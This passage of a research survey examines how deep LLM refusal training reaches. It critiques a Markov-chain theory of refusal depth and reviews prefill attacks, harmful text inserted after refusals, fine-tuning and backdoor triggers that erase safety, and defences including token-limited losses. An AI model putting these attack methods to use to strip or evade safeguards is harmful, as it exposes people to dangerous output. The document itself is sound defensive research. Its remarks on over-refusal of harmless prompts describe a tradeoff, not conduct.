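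The first condition makes training last until the remaining pushes would add up to less than δ. The second makes the total push large enough to outweigh the original chances of leaving.

A corollary turns this into a depth. Each refusal state gets its own learning-rate threshold α_r, calculated from its own row of Q₀, and its own minimum number of steps T_r. Kao and colleagues number the refusal states, treat the number as the depth, and define the optimal depth as

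r* = the largest r for which α > α_r and T > T_r

According to the corollary, training then makes every refusal state up to r* δ-absorbing.

### The worked example

With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount of 0.9, the formula for the number of steps gives 64.56, so training needs 65 steps. The example has two refusal states and one ordinary state. The bias is +1 for staying in a refusal state and −1 for leaving it, so each threshold is the largest entry in the row times 0.1.

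| Current state | Chance of moving to state 1 | To state 2 | To the ordinary state | Learning-rate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal state 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Refusal state 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary state | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | none |

After 70 steps at a learning rate of 0.075, only state 1 meets its condition, so r* is 1. At a learning rate of 0.09, both states meet their conditions, so r* is 2.

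These thresholds are the wrong way round. Before training, the model stays in state 2 with probability 80% and in state 1 with probability only 60%, yet state 2 supposedly needs the higher learning rate. The thresholds depend on the largest entry in each row, but that entry is the chance of staying, which training does not have to overcome. At a learning rate of 0.075, training shifts each entry by a total of about 0.75, which turns the row for state 2 into −0.65, 1.55 and −0.65. Because these are not valid probabilities, Kao and colleagues set negative entries to zero and rescale the row to add up to 1. The row becomes 0, 1 and 0, so state 2 is perfectly absorbing at a learning rate that the corollary treats as too low. With this procedure, learning rates of about 0.02 for state 1 and 0.01 for state 2 would be enough.

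The 65 steps are also far more than the example needs. At a learning rate of 0.075, state 2 becomes absorbing within two steps and state 1 within four. The formula measures how long the pushes take to fade, even if the states are already absorbing by then.

The theorem also depends on the rescaling. The proof uses the one learning rate at which the pushes add up to exactly the missing probability, but the theorem states the same result for every larger learning rate. Without rescaling, a larger rate pushes the "probability" of staying well above 1.

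### What the optimal depth leaves out

The required number of training steps depends only on the tolerance and the discount, so it is the same for every refusal state. Training beyond 65 steps therefore never secures a greater depth. Only the required learning rate can differ between depths. No entry of Q₀ can exceed 1, so with a bias of +1 and −1 the learning-rate threshold cannot exceed 1 − γ, which is 0.1 in the example. Any learning rate above 0.1 secures every refusal state, whether it stands for token 10 or token 10,000.

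So r* describes what a given amount of training can achieve. The formula doesn't penalize deeper refusal. It has no term for harmless requests that the model would decline, or for moving away from the base model, as the KL term in Young's objective does. It also doesn't include an attacker. Kao and colleagues mention that the bias could represent an attacker's preference for uncensored words, but the theorem requires a bias towards refusal.

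A more basic problem is that the theorem limits the chance of *leaving* a refusal, while shallow alignment is a failure to *reach* one after a harmful opening. Suppose that at each step a model in the ordinary state starts a refusal 20% of the time, writes something harmful 10% of the time and otherwise carries on. Even if every refusal is permanent, the model eventually writes something harmful with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or one in three. Further training of the refusal state can't lower that figure. In the example above, the bias for the ordinary state is zero, so training doesn't change the model's chance of starting a refusal.

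Kao and colleagues also explicitly assume that a model can never leave a refusal once the text contains one. If that were true, the theorem would be unnecessary, and the example, in which the model initially has a 40% chance of leaving state 1, would be impossible. Qi and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both recorded real models producing harmful output after starting to refuse.

The tolerance is also looser than it sounds, because it applies to every step. A model with a 1% chance of leaving its refusal at each token has a 63% chance of leaving it within 100 tokens. Keeping that chance below 1% requires a tolerance of about 0.0001, for which the formula gives 109 steps.

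### Whether a secured depth covers every smaller one

The corollary's claim about every refusal state up to r* is false as stated. The proof in the appendix relies on the "monotonicity of the bias requirements", meaning that a later state never needs a lower learning rate than an earlier one, but the corollary does not list this among its conditions.

A small change to the example makes the corollary fail. Suppose the training data's bias on state 1 is only a tenth as large, at +0.1 for staying and −0.1 for leaving. State 1's threshold rises to 0.6, and state 2's stays at 0.08. At a learning rate of 0.09, r* is still 2, so the corollary implies that both states are secure. But the row for state 1 changes only to 0.69, 0.11 and 0.11, which rescales to roughly 0.76, 0.12 and 0.12. The model still leaves state 1 about 24% of the time at each step.

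How likely this is in practice depends on where the training examples place their refusals. In one of the datasets that Kao and colleagues built, every refusal comes at the seventh position, so training on it would push hard there and perhaps very little at the second or third. When the examples cover all positions, thresholds probably tend to rise with depth, since Lyu and colleagues found that models fail more often after longer harmful openings. Either way, the problem is easy to fix by defining r* as the last depth before the first one that misses its threshold.

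### Rotating the phrases

The safety recovery examples of Qi and colleagues place a refusal at a random position. Kao and colleagues suggest a more systematic method of cutting a response into phrases and rotating them. Three phrases A, B, C become B, C, A, then C, A, B, and a third rotation restores the original order. If one of the phrases is a refusal, it appears once in each position across the three orders. Mathematicians call these rotations a cyclic group, because repeating a single rotation generates all of them and every rotation can be undone.

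The practical advantage of rotation is that a response of n phrases gives exactly n training examples, with the refusal in each position equally often, whereas random insertion trains some positions more than others. The rotated text may read oddly, since a response can begin with phrases that originally ended it.

In the theory, rotation rearranges the rows and columns of the bias matrix at each step. Under the resulting proposition, the required number of steps is roughly the old requirement or the length of the cycle, whichever is smaller. For three states and the same tolerance, that would cut training from 65 steps to 3.

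The example does not support this. Its bias matrix has +1 for staying in each of the three states and −1 for every other move, so rotating it changes nothing. Three updates without any rotation produce exactly the final matrix that Kao and colleagues report. The example is fast because a few steps were always enough at such a small size. And the corollary to the proposition uses the *larger* of the two numbers, which brings the requirement back to 65.

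In this theory, rotation has the side effect of also training the model to stay in ordinary states. It applies the bias to each state in turn, so the proposition's conditions can hold only if this happens. The example has one refusal state and two ordinary ones, and the chances of moving from the ordinary states to refusal fall from 10% and 20% to zero in three steps. Kao and colleagues warn that the model may become less useful as ordinary states become absorbing, meaning that the model cannot leave them, and advise training on few examples and stopping as soon as possible. They do not mention that this is also bad for safety. If an ordinary state includes the middle of a harmful answer, the trained model is less likely to break off than it was before.

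### Several models in place of one deep one

Another proposition concerns an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs a system combines. Kao and colleagues argue that a wider ensemble can make up for shallower alignment because its members can share the safety requirement. For each of three ways of combining W models, they give a limit on p, each member's risk of harmful output, that keeps the ensemble's risk below ε.

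If the ensemble counts as harmful whenever any member is harmful, each model's risk p can be at most ε / W. This requires more of each model than using a single model would, although Kao and colleagues present it as requiring less. To keep the overall risk at or below 10%, a single model can have a risk of up to 10%, but each of five models can have at most 2%. By the paper's formula, with a discount of 0.9, each of the five needs 58 training steps, compared with 43 for a single model.

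If the system averages the members' harmfulness scores and classifies the result as harmful when the average exceeds a cutoff τ, p can be at most ε × τ. Since τ is below 1, this is again stricter than the requirement for a single model.

Majority voting is the rule that can help. The paper's limit is

p ≤ 1/2 − √( ln(1/ε) / 2W )

This comes from a general inequality that is very conservative for small groups. The table compares it with the exact limit for independent errors, again for an overall risk of 10%.

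| Number of models | Allowed risk each, if any harmful member counts | Majority vote, paper's formula | Majority vote, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3% | none | 19.6% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 24.7% |
| 9 | 1.1% | 14.2% | 30.1% |

The formula implies that voting relaxes the requirement on each model only with eight or more models. An exact calculation shows that three models are enough to nearly double the allowed risk, so the case for voting is stronger than the paper suggests.

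The benefit of voting then depends on how independent the models' errors are. If five models each fail on 20% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, a majority fails on 5.8% of those requests. If they all fail on the same requests, the majority also fails on 20%, so voting doesn't help. If all five share one verdict half the time and err independently otherwise, the majority fails on 12.9%, which misses the 10% target.

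Shallow models are unlikely to make independent errors because they are built with the same weakness. A harmful opening that gets past one model's refusal phrases will tend to get past the others', and an attacker can look for requests that defeat most of the models at once. Even if their errors were independent, voting would raise the failure rate if the typical model failed more than half the time. In tests by Qi and colleagues, the aligned Llama-2 produced harmful output in 51.5% of cases when ten tokens were prefilled. A majority vote among three independent models with that failure rate would produce harmful output 52.2% of the time, and a vote among nine would do so 53.7% of the time.

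A stricter rule, refusing whenever any member of the ensemble refuses, would protect better. If five models each fail independently on 20% of harmful requests, all five would fail together on about 0.03%. But if each also wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests, again independently, the ensemble would refuse 23% of them. Adding models therefore creates the same tradeoff between safety and usefulness as adding depth, and each model increases the computation needed per answer.

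The proposition shows that, under majority voting, a larger ensemble needs fewer training steps. It does not show a tradeoff between ensemble size and depth, because it does not involve position in the response, and by the main theorem the number of training steps is unrelated to depth.

### The experiments

Kao and colleagues first simulated a chain of four states. The chance of leaving the refusal state fell from about 0.75 to below 0.01 within 50 steps, and slightly faster when they alternated among three bias matrices. They ran this simulation without a discount (γ = 1), which the theorem excludes and which makes its formula divide by zero. They also simulated five models and found that the maximum, mean and median risk all stayed below 10%, which was almost certain because each model was trained to a risk of 2%.

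They then trained three small language models on 100 harmful instructions, with answers from an uncensored model and "I cannot" as the refusal. The refusal comes first in the shallow version and at the seventh position in the deep version. The rotated version spreads refusals through the response at regular intervals. They gave each model the 330 HEx-PHI requests and had Llama-3.2-1B, a model with one billion parameters, rate the safety of the output from 0 to 1.

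| Model | Unaligned | Shallow | Deep | With rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Phi-2 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

Rotation does best, followed by deep and then shallow, in each of the 11 categories of harm on all three models. Such a consistent ordering is unlikely to be due to chance.

The judge is a likelier explanation. Its instructions describe it as a detector of jailbreaks and unsafe prompts, which is a different task from judging answers. A very small model may well score any text higher if "I cannot" is scattered through it, even if the harmful instructions are still there. The rotated version may also contain more refusals than the others, so its advantage may come from the number of refusals rather than their positions.

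The tests also define depth differently from most other work. "Deep" here means a refusal at position seven, while the recipe of Qi and colleagues places the refusal after up to 100 harmful tokens. Kao and colleagues report no test with a prefilled opening, so it is unknown how far into a harmful answer any of these models could be and still recover.

Kao and colleagues also did not test the theorem on language models. A test would require estimating the transition matrix, the bias and the discount for a real model, predicting r*, and checking whether refusals held as far as that depth and failed beyond it. They estimated none of these quantities and chose position seven without using the formula. If each instruction supplied one example, their three passes in batches of 16 came to about 19 updates, but the theory provides no way to convert those updates into its own steps.

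The ensemble experiment is even harder to interpret. Three shallow models together scored around 0.9 to 1.0, well above the deep Qwen model. On their own, however, they averaged 0.42, 0.43 and 0.45, and the mean of those scores is 0.43. Some further step must have raised the averaging ensemble's score, but the paper does not describe it.

*Safety Depth in Large Language Models* extends the rotation experiments to six models and reports better safety scores on all of them. Its December abstract keeps the Markov chain approach, the definition of depth as a designated position for the refusal, and the claim to a first theoretical result on the optimal depth. It adds that computation while answering could play a key role in safety, since larger ensembles can offset shallower alignment. It drops the February abstract's claim that rotation tightens the theoretical bounds and claims only that rotation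 improves safety scores, which the evidence supports better.

### A better use of the same framework

Kao and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept, acknowledging that they used small models and datasets and did not test usefulness exhaustively. They also note that a theory of behaviour may not capture how training proceeds. One reason is that a neural network uses the same weights for every state, so training can't change one row of the matrix without affecting the others. They discuss this coupling in an appendix, but the theorem doesn't account for it.

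The best argument for the approach is that it defines safety by the model's chance of ever reaching harm. This chance combines the model's behaviour at every position into one number, which neither a KL profile nor a recovery rate at a single depth can do. If the chain's states stand for positions in a harmful answer, the definition can help show how deep training should reach.

Suppose a harmful answer is complete after 50 tokens. Training to depth d gives the model a 5% chance of breaking off at each position up to d and a 0.1% chance at each position after that. Once the model has begun to comply, the probability that it finishes the answer is the product of one factor of 0.95 for each remaining trained position and one factor of 0.999 for each remaining untrained position.

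| Trained depth | Finishes the answer, no prefill | Finishes the answer, 20 tokens prefilled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 97% |
| 10 | 58% | 97% |
| 25 | 27% | 75% |
| 50 | 8% | 21% |
| 100 | 8% | 21% |

Training to depth 10 helps a good deal if the model starts the answer itself, but it doesn't help against a 20-token prefill. Training beyond depth 50 adds no protection in either case, because the harm is complete by then. The calculation also shows how strict the original definition is. It requires safety from every starting point, including one token before the harm, where this model would fail at least 95% of the time at any depth.

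A developer could do the same calculation for a real model by replacing the invented 5% and 0.1% with recovery rates measured at each position, and the 50 with the point at which each kind of answer becomes harmful. Subtracting the usefulness lost at each depth would then give a best depth that isn't set only by the training budget.

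## Threats that call for protection at different positions

A best depth calculated in this way would apply to only one threat, a harmful answer that starts at the first token. Harmful text can also appear after a safe beginning, and later training can weaken the safety behaviour. These threats differ in which positions most need protection, so counting tokens from the start of the response is a poor guide to all of them.

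### Harmful text after a safe beginning

When Lyu and colleagues inserted a harmful passage partway through a refusal, the safe beginning hardly helped a model that had not been trained to recover. A Llama-2-7B-Chat model further trained on ordinary refusals failed in 76.6% of cases with 25 inserted tokens and in 85.8% with 100. It failed about as often when the same number of harmful tokens came at the start of the response.

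Training on harmful openings only partly fixed this, while training on the weakest mid-response positions cut Llama-2's failures to below 6%. But mid-response training gave Llama-2 no extra protection against harmful openings, and it made Gemma-2 more vulnerable to openings of every length. With a 25-token opening, Gemma-2 failed 13.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% when trained on openings. Llama-3.1 gained extra protection only against openings of 75 tokens or more.

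An attacker who can write the start of a response can place harmful text at the very beginning or after a partial refusal, whichever works better against a given model. The table gives the higher of the two failure rates for each model and length.

| Harmful tokens | Llama-2, trained on openings | Llama-2, trained mid-response | Llama-3.1, openings | Llama-3.1, mid-response | Gemma-2, openings | Gemma-2, mid-response |
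|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18.4% | 6.5% | 18.3% | 1.9% | 13.2% | 13.8% |
| 50 | 22.3% | 11.0% | 23.7% | 4.2% | 17.0% | 18.1% |
| 75 | 27.6% | 13.5% | 27.8% | 10.9% | 23.3% | 27.1% |
| 100 | 34.3% | 21.2% | 35.3% | 23.1% | 24.8% | 29.2% |

By this measure, mid-response training is better by 11 to 20 percentage points on both Llama models and slightly worse on Gemma-2. Lyu and colleagues compared the two placements only separately, so the obvious next experiment is to train on both at once.

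They conclude that "depth alone is still an incomplete objective" and that models should learn to abandon harmful text wherever it appears. They are right if depth means trained depth, which doesn't cover the case where a refusal comes first. But the conclusion is too strong if depth means the ability to recover. Young's definition requires recovery from almost every opening in a chosen collection, and that collection can include partial refusals followed by harmful text. Under that definition, the experiment shows that earlier tests used too narrow a collection, which is useful to know but doesn't call for a different objective.

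The proposed remedy still requires a depth setting. It trains the model on harmful passages of exactly 50 tokens, and failures increase with passage length, from 1.9% at 25 tokens to 10.4% at 100 on Llama-3.1.

The failure rates are also less certain than they look. Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. A model that has already refused may return to safety without repeating a stock phrase, for example by suggesting a harmless alternative, and they would count this as a failure. A model that has learned not to rely on text in the middle of its own response might also break off harmless answers more often, but the experiments could not detect this because they did not include usefulness scores.

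In *No, of course I can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) made Llama-3-8B begin its responses to harmful requests with a refusal, and only 3.7% of the responses still turned out harmful. Harm that begins partway through a response is therefore mainly a concern where someone controls part of the response, or where later training has changed what the model does after refusing.

### How fine-tuning undoes safety training

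Developers and their customers often train a finished chat model further on their own examples, to teach it a task or a style. This fine-tuning can quickly remove safety behaviour. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 harmful answers in 2024, attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens of its responses.

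Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety through the same positions. An aligned model tends to open a helpful answer with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the examples in a task dataset usually begin directly with the answer. The model therefore gives the examples' first tokens low probability, so training on them produces large updates, which Qi and colleagues suggest may also disturb the openings of refusals. In one run on dialogue summaries, attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.1% within ten updates, then only to 25.5% after more than 600.

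*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) notes that the damage to safety from harmless fine-tuning sometimes peaks after as few as 100 examples. But when Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to classify news articles, the success rate of HarmBench attacks on the model rose only from 7% to 8%.

### Limiting change in the first five tokens

If fine-tuning does its damage at the first few tokens, a developer can try to hold those tokens in place. Qi and colleagues replaced the usual fine-tuning loss with

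Σ_t −(2/β_t) · log σ( β_t · log[ model(token t) / aligned(token t) ] )

The sum runs over the tokens of the example response. The fraction inside the logarithm is a token's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original aligned model. The function σ, also used in DPO, levels off as this fraction grows, so raising the token's probability further brings less and less reward. The number β_t sets how soon that happens at position t. The factor 2/β_t makes the first update the same size as in ordinary fine-tuning, whatever β_t is.

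The effect is easier to see in the gradient. Each token's usual push on the weights is multiplied by

2 / (1 + r^β_t)

where r is the fraction above. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for tokens two to five, and 0.1 for the rest, which gives these multipliers:

| Token's probability compared with the aligned model | First token | Tokens 2 to 5 | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
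| unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times higher | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 20 times higher | 0.37 | 0.005 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 times higher | 0.06 | 0.000002 | 0.67 |

Once training has made the third token of a harmful answer 20 times more likely, that token has almost no further influence on training. After the same increase, token 80 keeps 85% of its influence. If a token becomes less likely than in the aligned model, the multiplier on its influence rises above 1, towards a maximum of 2, and training makes the token more likely again.

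Qi and colleagues tested the loss on Llama-2 and compared it with a version that applies the same limit at every position. The backdoor column covers fine-tuning that teaches the model to give harmful answers when a request contains a secret phrase. The last column gives accuracy on grade-school math after fine-tuning on harmless math problems. Accuracy before fine-tuning was 25.5%.

| Limit on change | Attack success after 100 harmful examples | Attack success after a backdoor | Math accuracy |
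|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88.9% | 90.9% | 41.7% |
| weak at every token (β = 0.1) | 86.2% | 74.4% | 39.4% |
| moderate at every token (β = 0.5) | 7.2% | 24.3% | 34.8% |
| strong at every token (β = 2) | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| mainly on the first five tokens | 4.6% | 10.9% | 37.4% |

A strong limit at every token gave the best safety, but the model could no longer learn the task and lost most of the math ability it already had. Concentrating the limit on five tokens kept most of the protection and most of the learning. This had a smaller advantage over a moderate limit at every token, about 3 points on both the harmful examples and the math problems, but 13 points on the backdoor. On Gemma-7B, the five-token limit cut attack success after training on harmful examples from 81.6% to 1.9% and did not reduce math accuracy.

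Part of the protection comes from gradually warming up the learning rate. Every multiplier begins at 1, so the limit has no effect on the first update, and a few large early updates could break the refusals before the limit becomes effective. Qi and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. Without this warm-up, attack success after training on harmful examples was 29.1% instead of 4.6%. On the dialogue summaries, warm-up alone cut attack success from 23.4% to 3.8%, and adding the limit lowered it only to 3.2%. For that harmless dataset, a developer could get nearly all the benefit without protecting any particular position.

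Protecting the opening also doesn't cover fine-tuning that changes later parts of the response. Kazdan and colleagues tested a defence in which the original aligned model writes the first 15 tokens of each response and the fine-tuned model writes the rest. The defence reduced the success of two refusal-removing attacks by an average of 71%. Fine-tuning that left the refusal opening intact but trained the model not to follow through on it still succeeded in 29% to 60% of cases.

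### What happens to deeper training

Recovery training spreads safety behaviour over more positions, so that behaviour might survive fine-tuning better. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their recovery-trained Llama-2 on the same datasets, without limiting how much the model could change, and measured attack success on direct harmful requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Original model | With recovery training |
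|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Examples of an unconditionally obedient persona | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Backdoor, with the secret phrase | 90.9% | 80.0% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |

The deeper model held up well on harmless data but was still easy to break with harmful data. The test used ordinary requests, so it measured only whether the model still refuses at the start, not whether it can still abandon a harmful answer at token 100, which recovery training was meant to teach it to do.

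Zhang and colleagues did test that ability, by fine-tuning a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B on Alpaca's ordinary instructions. After 50 updates, its refusal rate following a 100-token harmful opening had fallen from 90% to 10%. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, so the drop didn't require updating the whole model.

These two results are compatible, because a model can keep refusing direct requests while losing its ability to recover from a harmful opening. Differences in model and data may also explain part of the gap between the results. A developer who runs only a standard safety test after fine-tuning could see a low attack success rate and miss this loss. Repeating the test with harmful openings of several lengths would reveal it.

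The five-token limit seems unlikely to prevent this loss. It leaves token 100 nearly free to change, and Qi and colleagues measured its benefits only on direct requests. When they applied the limit and warm-up to the model with recovery training, attack success after fine-tuning on harmful examples was 5.2%, compared with 4.6% for the original model with the same protection. The combination did better against the obedient persona (3.0% compared with 8.1%) and slightly worse against the backdoor. They saw no consistent benefit from using both.

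Early limits therefore preserve the decision to refuse, which ordinary safety training concentrates in the first few tokens, while recovery from a harmful opening depends on predictions much later in the response. Extending strong limits to those later positions would hurt task performance, since a strong limit at every token reduced math accuracy to 2.1%.

Extending the limit to later tokens might not work, because the limit applies only to the text in the fine-tuning data. If that text is harmless, a limit at token 100 controls how the model continues a harmless answer and only indirectly affects how it continues a harmful one. Mixing recovery examples into the fine-tuning data would directly address the model's lost ability to recover, and a developer could do this while keeping the limit on the first five tokens.

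Another option is to repair the model after fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues applied their method for strengthening late tokens to models that task-specific fine-tuning had weakened, and reported that it restored deep alignment.

### Protecting selected words at every position

Wang and colleagues chose which tokens to protect by identity instead of position. They had an aligned model answer harmful requests and, at each step, compared its probability for every token with the base model's. They called the 50 tokens with the largest average increase over the base model "safety tokens". For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten included "I", "cannot", "but" and "provide".

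To test whether the safety tokens matter, Wang and colleagues raised the scores of all 50 while Qwen2.5-7B was writing, and attack success fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. Raising the scores of 50 random tokens had almost no effect. However, banning the safety tokens raised attack success only to 41.5%. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the model cannot refuse effectively with other words, but most of its safe responses evidently remained safe under the ban.

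Their method adds a penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. At every position, the penalty grows as the model's probabilities for the safety tokens move away from those of a frozen aligned model, while other tokens can change freely. The frozen model supplies two sets of predictions, one based on the request and the response so far, and one based on the response alone. Harmful training examples make the first set less reliable, because an aligned model is less likely to refuse when its input contains a harmful answer. The method therefore shifts some weight to the second set when the training model's predictions for the safety tokens seem uncertain.

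On newer models, they compared this penalty with Qi and colleagues' five-token limit, using 5,000 fine-tuning examples, a tenth of them harmful. The table gives attack success on HarmBench, with accuracy on the fine-tuning task in brackets.

| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Five-token limit | Safety-token penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 94.5% (81.7%) | 80.0% (56.0%) | 29.5% (80.9%) |
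| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 95.0% (89.9%) | 45.5% (89.3%) | 13.5% (89.1%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 87.0% (75.6%) | 78.5% (77.6%) | 0.0% (75.8%) |
| Gemma-2-9B, math | 86.0% (75.7%) | 42.5% (78.6%) | 14.5% (79.8%) |

The five-token limit did far worse here than in the original experiments. The newer models may be one reason, but the length of training is another. Wang and colleagues' settings imply about 7,500 small updates, while Qi and colleagues' harmful fine-tuning took at most about 50 larger ones. The multiplier that reduces a token's effect on training gets very small but never reaches zero, so a long enough run can overcome the limit. The scoring also differed, since Qi and colleagues counted only responses with the highest harm score, while Wang and colleagues counted everything that a safety classifier marked as unsafe.

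The safety-token penalty works better in this test, but the choice of tokens explains only part of the gain. On the news task, attacks succeeded 73.0% of the time with a penalty on the whole vocabulary, 69.0% when the penalty was restricted to safety tokens, and 51.5% when the most important of those tokens were also given more weight. Adding the predictions based on the response alone lowered the rate to 10.5%.

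The method still depends on position, because the second set of predictions has full weight for the first N tokens and then fades. Safety was stable for N from 8 to 128, and Wang and colleagues argue that going deeper is unnecessary because refusals begin within the first five to ten tokens. Their results give this argument little support, since letting the weight fade raised the attack success rate from 10.5% to 13.5% on HarmBench and from 5.5% to 9.0% on a second benchmark, though the rate fell by about one point on a third.

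Methods of this kind are also limited by their reference model, the aligned model that they keep the fine-tuned model close to. Wang and colleagues used ordinary chat models as references. If the reference model would itself continue a harmful answer at token 100, staying close to it there preserves that weakness. A reference model with recovery training might help, provided that the fine-tuning data also included harmful openings on which to compare the two models.

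*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) proposes choosing where to apply protection based on the content of each example. A separate safety classifier scores the response as it unfolds, and fine-tuning reinforces the safe parts and suppresses the unsafe ones. If an answer turned harmful at token 200, fine-tuning would start suppressing it there, without anyone having to choose the position in advance.

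### When the weights are public

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can combine these protections. It can stop users from writing part of the response, which blocks harmful openings and harmful text placed after a refusal. If it sells fine-tuning, it can choose the training loss, mix in recovery examples and test the tuned model before the customer gets access.

A developer who publishes the weights gives up all of these controls. Users can write any part of the response themselves. The five-token limit and the safety-token penalty protect the model only if whoever fine-tunes it chooses to use them, and someone who wants to remove the safeguards won't use them.

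Most users have no such aim, but they can still lose the protection by accident. Zhang and colleagues' 50 updates used the kind of data an ordinary user might choose to improve a chatbot. A developer could help users who want to keep the protection, such as a business with a customer-service model, by publishing recovery examples with the weights, recommending a loss function and a warm-up, and providing a test with harmful openings.

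The prospects are worse for protection against deliberate misuse. Some researchers train open models to resist harmful fine-tuning, either by simulating attacks during training or by making harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that such models remained vulnerable to attacks that need no fine-tuning. A short generic opening alone, however, raised attack success by less than ten percentage points on an 8-billion-parameter model. They point out that these safeguards leave the harmful knowledge in the model. Zhang and colleagues say that no alignment method can guarantee safety once users control the whole system.

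When a model's weights are public, deeper safety training mainly protects against casual misuse, and only until someone fine-tunes the model. A developer who thinks a model would be too dangerous to release without safety training should not count on deeper training to make the release acceptable.

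## Depth in reasoning, conversations and agent tasks

Nearly all the experiments described so far use models that begin their answer with the first token. Many current systems work differently. A reasoning model first writes out its reasoning in a trace that can run to thousands of tokens. A user can spread a harmful request over several turns of a conversation, and an agent, a model that acts through software tools, may take dozens of steps on one task.

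"100 tokens deep" has no clear meaning for reasoning models and agents. In a reasoning model, the hundredth token usually falls early in the reasoning trace, before the answer begins. In an agent task, it might be part of a plan, a file name or a bank transfer.

### Where reasoning models decide

Harmful text in a reasoning trace is not necessarily a failure. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) argues that the final answer matters most, and that exploring a harmful reading of an ambiguous request can help a model answer it well. For reasoning models, depth is better understood as the ability to refuse in the answer after starting to reason towards compliance.

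Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether a model's reasoning trace affects the outcome. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, generated five traces per request and sampled five answers from each trace. Answers from the same trace agreed much more than answers from different traces did, so the outcome was not always settled before the reasoning began.

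They then took 32 requests whose outcome depended heavily on the trace, cut the traces after each sentence and let the model continue ten times from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied or refused. On a request for lessons in identity theft, the model refused in all 15 runs when the trace opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". When it opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might", the average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which had explicit training in reasoning about safety rules, the outcome became fixed more gradually. The two models also differ in size, so their training may not explain the difference.

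Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found much earlier signs of the decision whether to refuse. They trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four open models at the first token of the reasoning trace. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the classifier picked out the refused one 84% to 95% of the time, while the first word alone predicted the outcome much less well.

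They also cut traces at 20% of their length and sampled eight answers from each. Disagreement among the answers was below 0.2 on a scale where 1 is an even split, so roughly 95% of them agreed. Unless the model resumed its reasoning after the cut, this shows only that its answers were consistent at that point. It could still have settled on the opposite answer later. A test of individual sentences is more convincing. The text swung between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance at least once in 15% to 34% of traces, but 71% to 92% of those swings had no significant effect on the answer.

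These results are more compatible than they appear. Some requests are plainly harmful and others plainly harmless, so a classifier can predict most outcomes before the model starts reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues, however, selected requests for which the same model could produce either outcome.

Not all decisions form early. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that chooses whether to act or hold back. Three-quarters of the way through the trace, a classifier predicted the choice with a ranking accuracy of 64% to 68%, little better than from the input text alone. At the end, accuracy reached 97.6%, but the paper warns that the classifier may simply be picking up the explanation the model has just written.

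### Whether the decision lasts until the answer

Two studies of the same distilled DeepSeek models found the failure at opposite ends of the reasoning trace. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, compared each model with an ordinary chat model from the same family. The internal signal associated with refusal was similar in both while they read a harmful request, but in the reasoning model it dropped sharply at the first token of the trace. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found that the signal stayed high until the last few tokens before the answer, then dropped sharply. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop there.

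The most likely explanation is that they measured different things. Yin and colleagues trained their classifier on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it may respond partly to a harmful subject, whether or not the model is going to refuse. A small medical experiment in *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) separates recognition of harm from refusal. While reading the request, the model showed a safety concern in 11 of the 14 cases that it later refused. It showed the same concerns in the six unsafe cases where it complied, but no refusal formed in those cases. A model can evidently recognize harm throughout a long trace without acting on it.

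Both teams repaired their models at a single place. Yang and colleagues forced the trace to begin with one safety-related token, such as "Safety", which cut harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% on the Llama-based model and from 49.2% to 20.1% on the Qwen-based one. An eight-token phrase worked less well. A specially trained artificial token gave no protection at the start of the user's prompt, but at the start of the trace it brought the rates down to 2.2% and 4.8%. There it also raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 5.2% to 11.6% and from 13.2% to 37.2%, and about a quarter of the attacks in a set of disguised requests still succeeded.

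Yin and colleagues instead disabled 3% of the attention heads, the components that carry information between positions. This cut attack success to below 10%. They also trained on only the examples with the largest drop at the end of the trace, and got a comparable gain in safety with 1.7% of the usual data.

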